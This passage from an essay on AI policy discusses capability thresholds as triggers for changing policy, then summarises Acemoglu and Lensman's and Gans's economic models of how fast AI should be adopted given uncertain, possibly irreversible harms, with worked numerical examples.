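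They give two examples of triggers for reconsidering a plan that assumes slow progress: AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. The first may not be far off. A two-week project takes a person about 80 hours, which is five times METR's 16 hours, or 2.3 doublings. Those doublings would take about seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. A government would presumably want AI to succeed more than half the time before it changed course, which could add a long delay.

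Sarma and colleagues advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that their designers expected to remain hard for years, and policy hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their meaning when AI reaches them, so they recommend using thresholds to structure a continuing assessment.

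The same history could support the opposite conclusion. Policy may not have changed because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed those examinations. If officials can always decide that a threshold didn't mean much, a contingent plan easily turns into waiting. One compromise is to automate only the steps that are easy to reverse. For example, crossing a threshold could oblige a company to let outside testers in, while a ban would still need a separate decision.

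### Should AI spread slowly while people learn about the risks?

So far, waiting has meant delaying a policy. A government could instead delay the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to AI, whose output grows faster. AI may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. Leaving aside differences in detail, a sector should switch once

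extra output from AI > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss from being stuck)

In one example, people start with a 20% belief that a disaster will eventually come. If it is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance of it arriving in the first year is 1%. After 20 years without a disaster, the belief falls to about 8%. Half of the sectors using AI would be stuck, and the yearly damage in a sector would be one to five times what it produces.

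With these numbers, AI should spread very slowly. If its output grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old technology, the last sectors should adopt it after about 40 years. If its output grows by 3.8%, they should wait almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows along with AI's abilities. They discount the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly shrinks in present value. If a sector with damage of three times its output were stuck from the start, it would lose about 190 years of current output at the lower growth rate and about 1,050 years at the higher one.

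The result doesn't apply to every sector. By the same formula, the least dangerous sectors should begin after about 18 years at the lower growth rate and after 9 at the higher one. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that if the damage is smaller than what AI produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In this model, unregulated firms would adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use in each sector according to the harm it might do there. If that requires too much information, a government could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is clearer and let firms in other sectors choose whether to use it.

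Even at these modest growth rates, a sector that waits 20 years for a technology that grows 0.6 percentage points faster loses about an eighth of its output by the end. The model doesn't cover the loss from delay on a route with explosive growth, because it works only if AI's output grows more slowly than the 4% discount rate.

A more basic objection is that people in the model learn about the risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that appear only in real use. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a laboratory and still change how millions of people behave.

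Suppose that using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 35% chance that it also does harm of 30 a year. A year of full use would reveal whether it does. The expected loss in the first year is 0.5, since 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. But if people can stop using AI once they discover the harm, they have a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second year, an expected gain of 6.5. The expected total over the two years is 6, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected first-year loss.

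If people can't stop using AI, full adoption loses 0.5 a year. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm equals the fraction of the economy that uses AI. Under that assumption, using it in half the economy in the first year, and everywhere in the second if no harm has appeared, is worth about 1 over the two years. An early experiment can therefore be worthwhile even if the technology is irreversible.

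The next table gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn changes the best speed of adoption. Here, an optimist expects the benefits of AI to exceed the harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people discover harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only through real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

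Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and suggest that trying AI in a few sectors could be worthwhile. The two papers therefore disagree more about the kind of harm to expect than about economics. Gans's argument is stronger for effects on jobs, schools and public debate, which depend on how people respond and which governments can often limit afterwards. The case for delay is stronger for irreversible harms. It is strongest when testers can find the danger before release, because little learning is then lost by waiting.

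Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than Acemoglu and Lensman's example implies. They are reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster by now. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, we learn little about it from twenty safe years with weaker ones.

In both papers, the government controls how fast AI spreads through the economy. On a research-led route, the most dangerous period could come while the new systems are still inside the company that built them. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would not make that period safer, and using it there would not reveal what was happening inside the company.
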